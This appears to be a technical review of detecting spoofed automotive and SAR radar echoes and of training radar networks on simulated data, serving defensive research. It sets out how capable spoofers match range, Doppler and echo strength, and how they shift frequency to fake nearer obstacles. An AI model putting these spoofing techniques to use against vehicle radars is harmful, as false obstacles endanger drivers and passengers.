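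The simple network shows why one physical measure is not enough. Its spectrograms were useless, but it reached a DCS of 0.65, probably because it behaves almost like a linear function and scales any output with its input. Chen, Parker and Arora describe their measures as necessary but not sufficient. A high score confirms only agreement with their simplified reference, which uses the surface area of a body part as a stand-in for its reflectivity. The data also come from a single person.

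### What a generator of spoofed signals would need

These generators were designed for scenes without spoofing. To represent transmitted false targets, a generator would need a second transmitter with its own position, antenna and clock. The spoofer's signal travels only one way, so its received power falls with the square of the distance, whereas the power of an echo from a small object falls with the fourth power. The signal arrives from the spoofer's direction, whatever range its delay gives the false target. It also reflects off roads and walls, which gives the false target its own multipath. The spoofer's timing and phase errors need to vary from sample to sample, since a perfect copy of the radar signal represents only the most capable attacker.

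The output must also include phase and be taken before the detection threshold is applied. A ray tracer that outputs raw signals, like the one in *RadarTwin*, meets this requirement, and the spoofer's signal would add more terms to the sum over paths. That sum must then pass through a model of the receiver, because a strong signal can overload the electronics and distort the echoes from real objects too.

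Planted reflectors need no second transmitter, but simulating them can require a ray tracer that follows three bounces. A common type has three metal plates that meet in a corner, and a wave returns to the radar after striking all three. A simulator that stops after two bounces, like the one in *Sim2Radar*, would miss the main echo.

If the unspoofed samples come from recordings and the spoofed ones from a simulator, a network can tell them apart by the simulator's cleaner noise alone. It is safer to simulate each scene twice, with and without the spoofer, and apply the same noise and receiver faults to both versions. *RadarTwin* keeps the scene, the wave paths and the signal calculation separate, which would make such pairs fairly easy to produce. The unspoofed version must also include ghost targets that occur without an attack, for instance when a guardrail reflects the echo of a passing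 car. A detector not trained on these ghosts may mistake them for attacks.

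## What theory says about telling a false radar echo from a real one

Synthetic false echoes are useful for training only if they contain the errors a real spoofer would make, and physics determines which errors a spoofer can avoid. A real object's range, Doppler speed and echo strength all depend on the same position and motion. A spoofer has to imitate these quantities from a different position, using a signal it must first receive or predict.

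### Range must change at the Doppler speed

A radar calculates range from the beat frequency and speed from the phase change between chirps. Both depend on the same changing distance, so an object closing at a steady speed v has to satisfy

R(t + Δt) = R(t) − vΔt

A target closing at 20 m/s moves 2 m in 0.1 s, or about twelve range cells of 0.17 m. A false echo that has this target's Doppler shift but stays in one cell is therefore easy to expose. Smaller mismatches take longer to find. A velocity mismatch of 1.7 m/s adds up to one cell in 0.1 s, while a mismatch of 0.17 m/s takes a full second.

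The check must also allow for ambiguous speeds. With chirps 60 microseconds apart, the radar may report that the target is receding at 12.5 m/s when it is actually closing at 20 m/s. A check that ignored this would reject real cars.

In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) point out that the attack in *Who is in Control?* (2020) imitated motion only by shifting the false range step by step, so comparing the range change with the Doppler speed would expose it. They built a spoofer that controls delay and phase separately. When it imitated an emergency stop, the false range fell from 60 m to zero in about 3.5 seconds while the Doppler speed changed at the matching rate of 10 m/s². They ran this scenario and a false acceleration 15 times each, and the victim radar's readings matched the intended curves within the measurement error.

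The conditions made spoofing easier because the waveform was known and a cable connected the spoofer to the victim radar. The 28 MHz bandwidth also helped, since it gave range cells of 5.4 m, about thirty times coarser than in the example above. With finer cells, the spoofer would need more accurate timing, but it could still make range and speed agree.

### Echo strength and distance

A radar with transmitted power P_t and antenna gain G produces a power density of P_t·G/4πR² at range R. An object with radar cross-section σ scatters part of this power, which spreads out again on the way back. The radar's antenna has an effective area of Gλ²/4π and collects

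P_echo = P_t G² λ² σ / [(4π)³ R⁴]

A spoofer's own transmission, with power P_s and antenna gain G_s, spreads out only once:

P_direct = P_s G_s G λ² / [(4π)² R²]

When a target's distance from the radar halves, for example from 60 m to 30 m, its true echo should become 16 times stronger, a rise of 12 decibels. The direct signal from a constant-power transmitter making the same approach becomes only 4 times stronger, a rise of 6 decibels.

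A repeater with fixed amplification does not show this difference. The signal it receives has already weakened with the square of the distance, and its reply weakens by the same factor on the way back, so the echo's strength follows the fourth-power law. That strength is right for the repeater's own distance but wrong for the false one. Vennam, Jain and colleagues corrected this in *mmSpoof* by adjusting the gain to suit the false distance.

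Received power is a weak test because echoes vary naturally. A small change in viewing angle can alter a car's echo by the 6 decibels that separate the two laws. Komissarov and Wool suggest looking for a few weak chirps at the start of each frame, while the spoofer is still listening, but acknowledge that weather or fading could also change the received power. A device that returns the signal immediately has no listening period to detect.

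### A repeater cannot reply before it hears

A reply from a repeater at range R_s cannot reach the radar earlier than 2R_s/c after transmission, and any internal delay adds to the apparent range. A device that only repeats the signal it receives therefore cannot appear nearer than it is. To appear 10 m nearer, it would have to transmit 67 nanoseconds before the radar's waveform arrives.

Many automotive radars repeat the same chirp hundreds of times, so a spoofer can learn the pattern and transmit early. Because a linear sweep rises at a known rate, a spoofer can also make an object appear closer by raising the echo's frequency, which reduces the beat frequency just as a shorter delay would. A frequency shift Δf moves the apparent range by cΔf/2S, where S is the slope of the sweep. Vennam and colleagues used this method to place false objects nearer to the radar than their device.

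The violation of causality is then visible only at the start of each chirp. The echo from a real object 10 m nearer would arrive 67 nanoseconds before the shifted copy. That gap is less than 0.2 per cent of a 40-microsecond chirp, and many radars discard the first samples anyway.

### What survives a capable spoofer

The device in *mmSpoof* controls false range, speed and strength together, and it worked outdoors against a commercial radar. Against such a spoofer, agreement between range and Doppler speed does not prove that an echo is real. Echo strength remains a weak statistical clue. The causality limit holds only if the spoofer cannot predict the waveform.

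Direction is harder to fake. A car 1.8 m wide at a distance of 10 m spans about ten degrees, whereas all the false points from a single transmitter arrive from the same bearing. A radar with fine enough angular resolution can detect that the supposed car has no width. At longer distances, a real car also appears at a single bearing, so width no longer distinguishes it from a false one.

Widely separated radars provide another test. Suppose three stand in a row, 50 m apart, and a spoofer 100 m in front of the middle one adds 50 m to every range. The outer radars measure 161.8 m, but a real object 150 m in front of the middle radar would be 158.1 m from them. The difference of 3.7 m is more than twenty range cells. If the radars are only 0.75 m apart, as they might be on one car, the difference shrinks to about a millimetre. Calatrava and colleagues describe several such networked defences.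 They also describe cooperating jammers that infer the layout of the network and send each radar a matching false target.

### Why an unpredictable waveform helps

A radar has a record of the waveform it just transmitted, which a spoofer has to work out. Keeping a fixed waveform secret offers little protection, because a listener can estimate the parameters of many different chirps from the signal, as Graff and Humphreys showed in simulation. The radar therefore has to change its waveform faster than the spoofer can estimate it.

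In the simplest case, the radar gives chirp n a random phase φ_n and subtracts the same phase on reception. In a true echo, the two cancel. If the spoofer replays the previous chirp, a random phase φ_(n−1) − φ_n remains. Over N chirps, the amplitudes of the true echo add up to N, while the false echo's add up to about √N. This lowers the power of the false peak by a factor of N, or 27 decibels for a frame of 512 chirps.

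The false energy remains but is spread over all speeds, and each chirp still contains a clear peak at the false range. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) warns that phase changes affect measured speed and angle in ways that can strengthen an attack, so the radar needs additional filtering. Varying the bandwidth or the chirp duration also has drawbacks, since bandwidth determines range resolution and duration affects how recent the measurement is.

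In *BlueFMCW*, the radar cuts each chirp into 32 pieces and transmits them in random order. The beat frequency of a true echo depends only on its delay and the chirp's slope, so it is the same in every piece. A false signal with a different order produces a beat frequency that jumps from piece to piece, which scatters the false range. The receiver puts the pieces back in order, which makes the phase of the true echo continuous and preserves the full range resolution.

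In simulations with one to ten interfering radars, the true peak was typically about 19 decibels stronger than the strongest false one, compared with 2 decibels for an ordinary chirp. A poorly chosen slope spread the false signal over only two frequencies instead of 131, causing a 7-decibel loss. The false signal's scattered energy raised the noise floor. None of the simulated attackers listened to the hops and adapted to them.

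*Who is in Control?* proposes varying the starting frequency, slope and phase of the radar's chirps as a form of challenge and response. This works against a spoofer that has to predict the waveform. It does not expose a repeater that returns the current chirp with only a delay added, because the copy keeps all the chirp's random features.

A random slope does disrupt the frequency-shift trick. A shift of 6.7 MHz moves a false object by 10 m at a slope of 100 MHz per microsecond, but by 12.5 m at 80 MHz per microsecond. If the slope varies between these values within a frame, the false object smears over about fifteen range cells. The slides for *mmSpoof* list changing the parameters with every chirp as a countermeasure. A spoofer that measures each new slope quickly enough could still correct for it during the rest of the chirp.

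Military experience fits this analysis. According to Calatrava and colleagues, attacks that pull a radar's tracking outwards remain effective against radars that vary their frequency or pulse timing, while attacks that pull it inwards are more vulnerable to such variation. Varying the signal unpredictably therefore protects best against false obstacles that appear nearer than the spoofer, and less well against a car ahead that masks its own echo and appears farther away than it is.

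### The limit set by noise

A spoofer that copies each pulse has to measure it first, which introduces errors. Blakely and Pethel (2022), in *Quantum Limits to Classically Spoofing an Electromagnetic Signal*, showed that quantum mechanics makes some error unavoidable in an idealised setting. Blakely, Pethel and Jacobs (2023), in *Revealing spoofing of classical radar using quantum noise*, added thermal noise, digitisation and signal loss to the analysis.

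In their model, the radar gives every pulse a random amplitude and phase, which together form a complex number α known only to the operator. A true echo has the average value √τ·α, where τ is the share of the energy that survives the round trip, and a noise level N₀, expressed in photons. The spoofer measures the pulse as accurately as quantum mechanics allows and sends a copy. The copy has the same average but more noise:

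N₁ = N₀ + √τ · (1 + ξ′/2)

The 1 represents quantum noise. Half of it is already in the pulse, and half comes from measuring both components of the signal at once. The term ξ′ is the noise the spoofer adds by digitising its measurement.

If true and false pulses are equally likely, the best possible detector classifies a pulse correctly with probability

P = ½ · (1 + ½‖ρ₁ − ρ₀‖)

Here ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the quantum states of true and false pulses. The quantity between the double bars is 0 if the states are identical and 2 if a measurement can separate them perfectly. An ideal receiver would subtract the expected echo, count the remaining photons and report a spoof if there were too many, but existing microwave photon counters are too inefficient for this. The practical alternative is a heterodyne receiver, which measures amplitude and phase much as an ordinary coherent radar does. It flags pulses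 too far from the expected value, and its calculated performance is nearly optimal.

Blakely and colleagues calculate that for a 100 GHz radar and a target 10 km away, even the best possible method of telling a false echo from a real one using a single pulse improves on a coin toss by only about one in a hundred million. They propose combining many pulses, and estimate that at 1 km about 120 milliseconds would be enough at 500,000 pulses per second.

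That estimate appears far too optimistic. The formulas behind it imply that the receiver would flag 36.78 per cent of true pulses and 36.79 per cent of false ones. In 120 milliseconds the radar sends 60,000 pulses, so a spoofer would cause about 7 extra flags, while chance alone typically changes the count by about 120. To be right 95 per cent of the time, the receiver would need roughly 200 million pulses, or six minutes. The model also assumes that the operator can predict the true echo exactly, although a real target's reflectivity and distance are uncertain.

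The limit rules out a perfect copy but does not provide a practical detector. At 1 km, nearly all the extra noise in the example comes from digitisation, even with a 32-bit converter, and quantum noise dominates only beyond about 88 km. Blakely and colleagues say the approach is impractical against current spoofers, whose larger errors other methods can already detect. *Revealing spoofing of quantum illumination using entanglement* (Blakely, Pethel and colleagues, 2024) extends the question to proposed radars that use entangled fields.

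### Checking a network's output against a physical model

Plausibility checks can also come after the neural network. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* describes a check on a network that estimates a vehicle's position, size and heading from a single radar frame. A physical model uses these estimates to calculate which sides of the vehicle should be visible to the radar, how strongly each part should reflect and how many points it should produce. The model accounts for the fourth-power law and for the rotation of the wheels, which spreads their echoes over many Doppler speeds.

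The program compares this expected signature with the measured point cloud by the position, number and strength of the points. For each, it calculates a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution would have to shift to match the other. It repeats the comparison with the vehicle rotated in one-degree steps, up to ten degrees either way, and keeps the heading with the lowest total score.

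The test used 1,192 frames of one vehicle, recorded indoors with a stationary radar. The correction reduced the standard deviation of the heading errors by 19 per cent, from 5.27 degrees to 4.24. The share of frames with errors of at least five degrees fell from 23.7 to 15.9 per cent. However, the physical model is imprecise. When the researchers gave it the correct heading in 7,324 other frames, it still changed the heading by 3.35 degrees on average.

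None of the data described contained spoofed input, though the recordings included stray multipath reflections. The scoring would need to change before it could reject a false vehicle. It rescales the three distances within each frame, so some heading always scores best, however poor the match. A fixed limit on the original distances could reject a crude, single-point ghost, but a better spoofer could add detail. Calatrava and colleagues report that jammers can already imitate the small Doppler shifts of rotating or vibrating parts.

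### What remains for a learned detector

A program can calculate the disagreement between range and Doppler speed directly, so a network doesn't need to learn that relation from examples. Learning is more useful for clues that no simple formula captures, such as a transmitter's phase noise, traces of its digital memory, or an unusual combination of echo strength, width and multipath. *Who is in Control?* uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns the boundary of normal signals and flags anything outside it. In its test, which included 3,000 spoofed signals, the features of true and spoofed signals formed distinct groups. Such a detector may learn the faults of one transmitter and miss signals from another.

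*Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (2026) uses machine learning to detect a reflecting surface that matches the delay of a real vehicle's echo and changes only its Doppler shift. The power of the false echo grows with the square of the number of elements in the surface, so a large surface can return a stronger echo than the vehicle. But the measured range still follows the real vehicle. If the false speed is off by 5 m/s, the change in range it predicts over a tenth of a second differs from the measured change by 0.5 m, or about three range cells of 0.17 m. A learned detector would help mainly by deciding sooner or by finding speed offsets too small for this comparison to detect.

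Calatrava and colleagues warn that learned classifiers of jamming need large amounts of training data and can overfit to the simulated environment. The physical constraints suggest reducing that risk by training on false echoes that obey every rule a capable spoofer can obey, so that the network has to rely on the errors such a spoofer can't avoid. If the false echoes in the training set have inconsistent range and speed, a network can score well by detecting that error alone, and will then miss a spoofer that makes the two agree.

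## Radar models trained on synthetic data and tested on real measurements

Simulated false echoes are useful for training a detector only if models trained on the same simulator's unspoofed echoes also work on a real sensor. Researchers have tested this prerequisite many times, without an adversary present. The longest series of tests is on target recognition in SAR images, where measured images of foreign military vehicles are scarce and two public collections let different groups compare their results.

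### MSTAR and SAMPLE

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a set of airborne SAR images that two US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. Researchers usually work with ten classes of vehicle, including the T-72 and T-62 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a D7 bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle at a resolution of 0.3 m, and each class includes views from nearly every compass direction. In the standard test, a model trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal, then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees.

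Networks trained on the measured images classify about 95 per cent of the test images correctly. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, explain why this figure overstates how well the networks recognise vehicles. The same vehicles stand in the same places in the training and test images, so a network can recognise a vehicle partly by the bushes around it. MSTAR contains three different T-72s, and they retrained an established network on only one of them at a time. The network recognised 93 per cent of the images of the tank it had trained on, but only 72 per cent of the images of the other two, which carry different equipment. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80 to 68 per cent.

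SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, pairs each measured radar image with a computed one. It contains 1,345 pairs in ten vehicle classes, five of which also occur in MSTAR. Three features make transfer easier than it would be in practice. First, the viewing directions cover only 10 to 80 degrees, which leaves out the head-on and side views that may be the hardest. Second, the developers used 3D models of the same vehicles that were measured, and refined them with notes and photographs from the measurements. Third, they shifted each measured image to align the vehicle with its position in the matching computed image, which a real user could not do without already knowing the vehicle's class.

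Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux measured how much these advantages matter, using training methods that Inkawhich and colleagues had tested on SAMPLE. The best of those methods had reached 91 per cent accuracy on measured images after training on computed ones alone. When Camus and colleagues undid the alignment of the test images and added the other T-72s and BMP-2s from MSTAR, the best accuracy fell to 49 per cent. Shifting the training images at random by up to five pixels raised it to 66 per cent, so misalignment explains only part of the loss. The harder test still kept the narrow range of angles, and for most classes the 3D models still matched the real vehicles.

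High scores on SAMPLE need careful interpretation. In *Soft Segmented Randomization*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, on SAMPLE's synthetic images. Their method raised its accuracy on the measured images from 52 to 95 per cent. It fits three bell curves to the brightness values of each image, one mainly describing the ground, one the shadow and one the vehicle. During training, it randomly changes the mean and spread of the ground and shadow curves, leaves the vehicle curve unchanged and adds noise.

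Strong noise alone gave 62 per cent, while changing the brightness curves without adding noise gave 90 per cent. The network had evidently relied on the simulator's unrealistic ground. A simple contrast adjustment combined with noise also reached 90 per cent, so the more elaborate method adds only a few points. Kim and colleagues also pasted the measured vehicles onto other MSTAR backgrounds and still got 93 per cent. But they did not test vehicles that differed from their 3D models, one of the two changes that had worsened the earlier methods' results.

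### Synthetic training with imperfect vehicle models

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux made their own training set without SAMPLE's advantages. They used MOCEM, a simulator that the French company Scalian DS develops for the French defence ministry. MOCEM searches a 3D model for shapes that return strong echoes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each shape's contribution with a formula. It produces a list of thousands of scattering centres.

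The team downloaded one ready-made 3D model per class and did not correct its errors. The bulldozer's blade was raised in the model but lay on the ground in the MSTAR photographs, some turrets pointed the wrong way, and a log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle had the properties of metal. The team matched only the characteristics of the radar, which a real user would know.

With these images, the best earlier method recognised 27 per cent of the MSTAR test images, or 54 per cent with random shifts. Guessing would give about 10 per cent. Training converged normally, so a developer without measured images would have had no warning of the low accuracy.

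The team's own method, later named ADASCA, gives every image a new random background, noise level, resolution and vehicle position each time the network trains on it. It also deletes half of the vehicle's brightest points. The team then applies adversarial training with small changes to the pixels. The table shows how accuracy on MSTAR rose as the team added each component.

| Training set-up | Accuracy (%) |
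|---|---|
| ResNet18, background brightness set close to the real value | 23.5 |
| with random shifts | 43.1 |
| with random background, noise, resolution and missing bright points | 50.5 |
| with adversarial training | 66.7 |
| with a larger network | 73.4 |
| with predictions averaged over ten networks | 74.2 |
| with predictions averaged over shifted copies of each test image | 75.3 |

Randomising the background helps more when the developer's guess at the background is poor. The first two rows assume a good guess, and randomisation added 7 points. With a background 5 decibels darker, the network with random shifts reached only 25.5 per cent, and randomisation added 25 points. Adversarial training added 16 points even though nobody was attacking the images, plausibly because it makes the network rely less on fine pixel patterns that only the simulator produces.

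Accuracy varied widely between classes. The networks recognised 96 per cent of the self-propelled howitzer images but only 48 per cent of the scout car images. They recognised 77 per cent of the T-72 images and 80 per cent of the BMP-2 images, more than the network trained on measured images of a different vehicle of the same class. Camus and colleagues suggest that synthetic training might match measured training in realistic conditions. However, their comparison covers only two classes, and the network trained on measurements had a smaller architecture than ADASCA and did not use its averaging.

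### Two simulators and a rough ground

In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2026) tested how much differences in simulator physics matter. They kept the 3D models, materials and training method the same and changed only the simulator. The MOCEM simulator follows up to three bounces and keeps only the types of echo for which it has a formula. Salsa, a newer one from the same company, traces rays through up to five bounces and computes whatever echoes result.

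Networks trained on MOCEM images now scored 80.6 per cent on MSTAR. The team attributes the improvement over 2022 to better treatment of scattering centres that lie between pixel centres. Networks trained on Salsa images scored 86.4 per cent, and those trained on both sets scored 87.9 per cent. Many of the remaining errors involved similar vehicles. The networks mistook 20 per cent of the T-72s for T-62s.

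In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), the team examined the ground under the vehicle. Part of the radar wave bounces off the ground onto the vehicle, or the other way round, before it returns. A simulator that omits these paths removes a good deal of the vehicle's signature, and one that assumes a perfectly flat ground makes them too strong and too narrowly directed. The team computed the same 21,600 images with different grounds and trained networks on each version:

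| Simulated ground | Accuracy on MSTAR (%) |
|---|---|
| No echoes between vehicle and ground | 77.9 |
| Flat | 79.4 |
| Gently undulating (worst of nine rough grounds) | 82.3 |
| Moderately rough bare soil (best of nine) | 86.4 |
| All nine rough grounds mixed | 86.5 |

Averaging the predictions of five networks raised the last figure to 87 per cent. The mixture is the most useful of these results, because a developer can identify the best single ground only by looking at the test scores. Accuracy stayed near 85 per cent when the density of simulated rays was between one per square millimetre and one per square centimetre. It fell to 79.5 per cent at one ray per 100 square centimetres, a smaller drop than leaving out the ground echoes caused. At one ray per square centimetre, a single graphics processor computed all the images in about seven minutes.

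As far as the team knows, the MSTAR vehicles all stood in the same field, so the team used simulated images instead to test whether mixed training helps when the ground changes. Networks trained on one ground lost an average of 3.7 points when tested on another, while those trained on all nine still averaged 93.6 per cent.

MSTAR has been the test set for this work since 2022, and the method may have become tailored to it through four years of design choices. The paper on the two simulators partly addresses this concern by mentioning a blind trial with other vehicles and another radar, in which the people who trained the networks never saw the test images. It describes the results as similar but gives no figures. The researchers work for the simulators' developer and for the ministry that funds them. An independent repeat with published scores would strengthen the case considerably.

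### Finding vehicles in a larger scene

A recogniser receives an image that already contains a vehicle, but in use a detector must find the vehicle first. Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, trained two detection networks on simulated vehicles pasted into measured MSTAR landscapes and tested them on measured vehicles pasted into other measured landscapes.

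Such tests usually report average precision (AP), which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct; 100 per cent is perfect. A detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a chosen threshold. The two networks scored 89 and 91 per cent at a threshold of 25 per cent, and 49 and 83 per cent at the more usual threshold of 50 per cent. The team argues that small vehicles make the stricter threshold too sensitive, but the drop to 49 per cent still means that one network often misplaced its boxes.

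A network trained on pasted vehicles can learn to find the edges of the inserted patch instead of the vehicle. The team checked for this with mosaics of original MSTAR images, in which every vehicle kept its own surroundings. The scores at the looser threshold were 98 and 85 per cent, so the networks did not depend on traces of pasting. The team also designed a test with simulated trees and houses pasted into the landscape, which a network that had learned to detect pasting errors would report as vehicles. Studies that insert simulated false echoes into real recordings need a similar control.

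### Searching for the hardest conditions

ADASCA chooses backgrounds and sensor settings at random, so most training images are neither especially easy nor especially hard. Clark, Walters and Zelnio (2024), in *Adversarial physics-based augmentations for robust training using synthetic data*, search for the hard ones. Their augmentations vary the target, the background and the sensor, and an adversarial learning strategy explores the background and sensor variations while the network trains. In its simplest form, such a search changes the inner step of adversarial training:

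minimise over θ the average of [ max over s in S of L(f_θ(x_s), y) ]

Here x_s is the image of a vehicle under background and sensor settings s, and S is the range of allowed settings. θ, f, L and y are defined as before. If a network performs poorly on low-resolution images with bright backgrounds, it is trained on more of them until it improves.

Ordinary adversarial training changes individual pixels and can produce images that no radar would record. Searching over physical settings avoids this as long as the simulation is accurate and the range S is realistic. If S is too wide, the search will select settings that bury the vehicle in so much clutter that the network can learn nothing. The same procedure could also search over the delay, strength and phase errors of a false echo, which would make it adversarial training against a spoofer.

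### People in a corridor

At short range, the background can dominate the result even more than in SAR. Trinh and colleagues used their simulated corridor to train a ResNet18 to tell whether the real corridor was occupied, and then to count the people in it, from zero to two. The network trained only on simulated range-Doppler maps and was tested on recordings from a 60 GHz radar at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

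To correct the overly clean background of the simulated maps, the program compares every cell, S(i,j), with a random noise value, N(i,j), and keeps the larger one:

S̃(i,j) = max(S(i,j), N(i,j))

Suppose an empty cell has a simulated level of −150 decibels and a cell containing a walking person has −90. If the noise value for both is −115, the empty cell rises to −115 and the person's cell stays at −90. The operation raises the background to the noise level without changing any echo above it.

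The team compared two ways of choosing the noise. Plain domain randomisation drew the noise's average level from a wide range of −130 to −100 decibels and its standard deviation from 1 to 4 decibels. Calibrated domain randomisation took both numbers from a ten-second recording of the empty corridor, which needed no labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so a network that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent with two classes and 33 per cent with three.

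| Training data | Occupied or empty (%) | Number of people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 50 | 33 |
| Random noise level | 83 | 61 |
| Calibrated noise level | 97 | 72 |

Without the correction, the network did no better than guessing. A correction using only two numbers from an empty corridor raised its accuracy to 97 per cent. Counting people remained difficult, mainly because the signatures of two people can overlap.

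The result comes from a single corridor, where the same radar was used for both calibration and testing. A different building would need at least a new calibration recording, and the study did not test whether that would be enough. The correction is also physically crude. Real noise adds to an echo, whereas the clamp replaces weak cells with noise and leaves strong ones as the simulator computed them. Because it draws the noise for each cell independently, it cannot reproduce clutter that forms a pattern across neighbouring cells.

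### Doors and household objects

Training on simulated data can also help a network that is then trained on real recordings. Bejerano and colleagues trained a door detector on 270 frames from *Sim2Radar* and then on real frames from a public collection of indoor recordings. They trained a second detector of the same design on the real frames only. The figures are AP at an overlap of 30 per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

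| Real training frames | Real data only (%) | Simulated data first (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6.8 ± 3.5 | 10.1 ± 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 37 | 15.1 ± 3.6 | 16.0 ± 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 92 | 33.1 ± 7.8 | 36.3 ± 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 185 | 48.7 ± 7.1 | 49.9 ± 7.0 | 1.2 |
| 371 | 63.9 ± 3.3 | 67.5 ± 3.4 | 3.7 |

The average improved in all five settings, but in most of them the gain was smaller than the spread between runs. Even for the largest gain, a simple t-test on the published figures gives a probability of about 12 per cent that chance alone would produce a difference this large. Simulated data reduced the spread with 92 real frames but more than doubled it with 18 and 37, so Bejerano and colleagues' statement that simulated data made the results more consistent does not hold in every setting. More real data helped far more than simulation did, since going from 185 to 371 real frames added 15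 points without any simulated data.

*RadarTwin*, from largely the same group, examines which parts of a radar signature a simulator reproduces accurately. The researchers placed household objects on a turntable, recorded them at distances of 0.5 to 2 m, and simulated the same objects in a scanned model of the room. This let them study four possible sources of the sim-to-real gap separately.

- **Shape** transferred well. A round can returns a nearly constant echo as it turns, while a bottle or a metal corner produces peaks whenever a surface faces the radar. For objects that the radar could locate cleanly, the simulated and measured rankings by this property had a correlation of 0.89.
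- **Material** transferred in direction but not in strength. Metal was brighter than plastic in both kinds of data, but the simulator exaggerated the difference. It also made filled bottles too dim because it modelled the plastic surface and ignored the liquid inside.
- **Size** was beyond the radar's ability. The food cans differed mainly in height, which this antenna array cannot measure. The simulator had access to the full 3D shape and could produce a relation between size and brightness that the real radar did not show.
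- **Multipath** from the room caused the largest part of the gap. With a corner reflector at 2 m, about 75 per cent of the measured energy arrived from beyond the reflector. A simulation of the reflector alone had a correlation of −0.24 with the measured range profile, and adding the room raised it to 0.42.

The researchers then mounted the radar on a small robot and tested whether a model trained on simulated data could recognise eleven objects without any labelled recordings. In a squash court, the model identified objects correctly 23 per cent of the time as the robot drove past, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 19 per cent when every surface in the simulated room was given the same material, and to 14 per cent when the room was removed from the simulation. In a furnished atrium, the model did no better than chance.

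*RadarTwin* also reports an accuracy of 95.3 per cent for twelve objects, but that test was much easier because the objects were on the turntable and the classifier had about 14 labelled real rotations of each. The same classifier reached 89.7 per cent without any simulated training data, so simulation added 5.6 points. Even the test without labels used some real data, because the program adjusted its features to the statistics of the unlabelled test recordings, which a developer could not do before the radar was in place.

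### Cars on real roads

In 2024, Bialer and Haitman ran a larger test with driving data. They trained three detection networks on 10,000 images from *RadSimReal* and tested them on three sets of real recordings. The table gives the AP for cars from one network, a U-Net, at 30 per cent overlap.

| Test recordings | Trained on the same collection (%) | Trained on simulation (%) | Trained on another real collection (%) |
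|---|---|---|---|
| RADDet | 83.0 | 82.2 | 19.5 |
| CARRADA | 49.0 | 62.5 | 56.8 |
| CRUW | 78.8 | 77.5 | not tested |

On RADDet and CRUW, synthetic training nearly matched real training. Adding RADDet's real images to the synthetic ones raised the score by only about one point. Synthetic training's advantage on CARRADA probably reflects the small size of that collection's training set, 2,208 images. The advantage disappeared at an overlap of 50 per cent, where real training scored 44.7 and synthetic training 44.0. All three collections came from the same type of prototype radar, and the simulated images incorporated its measured response. The test therefore shows that the networks could cope with new streets, but not how they would perform with a different radar.

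Mishra, Bansal and Bharadia (2026), in *RLM*, used different radars for the synthetic and real data. They computed 879,383 radar images from 110 hours of simulated driving and paired each with a description of where the surrounding vehicles were, such as "three vehicles in the right adjacent lane". They trained a network to match the images with the descriptions, then trained it on labelled recordings from RADIATE, a dataset recorded with a rotating radar quite unlike the simulated one.

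Standard training of this kind counts one description as right and all others as equally wrong. Mishra, Bansal and Bharadia gave partial credit to descriptions of similar scenes. If d_ij is the number of vehicles by which scenes i and j differ, added up over all lanes and distances, the credit is proportional to

exp(−α · d_ij²)

With α = 1, a scene that differs by one vehicle gets 37 per cent of the credit given to an exact match, and a scene that differs by three gets about 0.01 per cent.

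All the networks compared here started from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on ordinary pictures and captions. Without simulated radar data, the detector reached an AP of 42.7 per cent on RADIATE at an overlap of 50 per cent. Standard training on the simulated pairs raised this to 46.6 per cent, and training with partial credit raised it to 52.5 per cent. The spread over three runs was about one point, so these gains are much clearer than those of *Sim2Radar*. With simulated training and half of the real labels, the detector scored 44.5 per cent, slightly more than it did with all the real labels and no simulated training.

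The team also tested the detectors in snow, fog and rain, where simulated training with partial credit raised the AP from 56.3 to 61.2 per cent. Both figures are higher than the scores on the whole test set, so the bad-weather recordings must have been easier in other respects. The benefit persists in these recordings, but the figures do not measure the effect of weather itself. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of language from that of the underlying vehicle counts. A network trained directly on the counts might have done as well.

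### What closed the gap

The studies used very different amounts of real data before the final test, which makes their scores hard to compare directly.

| Study | Real data used before the test | Most useful change | Score before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camus and colleagues, 2022 | No recordings of the vehicles | Random backgrounds and positions, adversarial training, larger network | 24 → 75 |
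| Camus and colleagues, 2026 (ground study) | No recordings of the vehicles | Echoes from rough ground | 78 → 86 |
| Trinh and colleagues | Ten seconds of an empty corridor | Measured noise level | 50 → 97 |
| *RadarTwin*, without labels | Statistics of unlabelled recordings | Simulated room with materials | 14 → 23 |
| Bialer and Haitman | The radar's measured response and noise | Not isolated | close to real training |
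| Bejerano and colleagues | 371 labelled frames | Training on simulated frames first | 64 → 68 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 20,753 labelled frames | Simulated scenes with graded descriptions | 43 → 52 |

Where researchers isolated a cause, it was usually in the surroundings or the sensor. A more realistic ground, room or noise level helped networks trained on quite inaccurate 3D models. The best remedy depended on what the developer could know in advance. Varying the background widely worked better than guessing when it was unknown, as with ADASCA, but in the corridor a short measurement worked better than wide variation. Neither method can add echoes that the simulator never computed, so developers had to include the ground and the room in the simulation.

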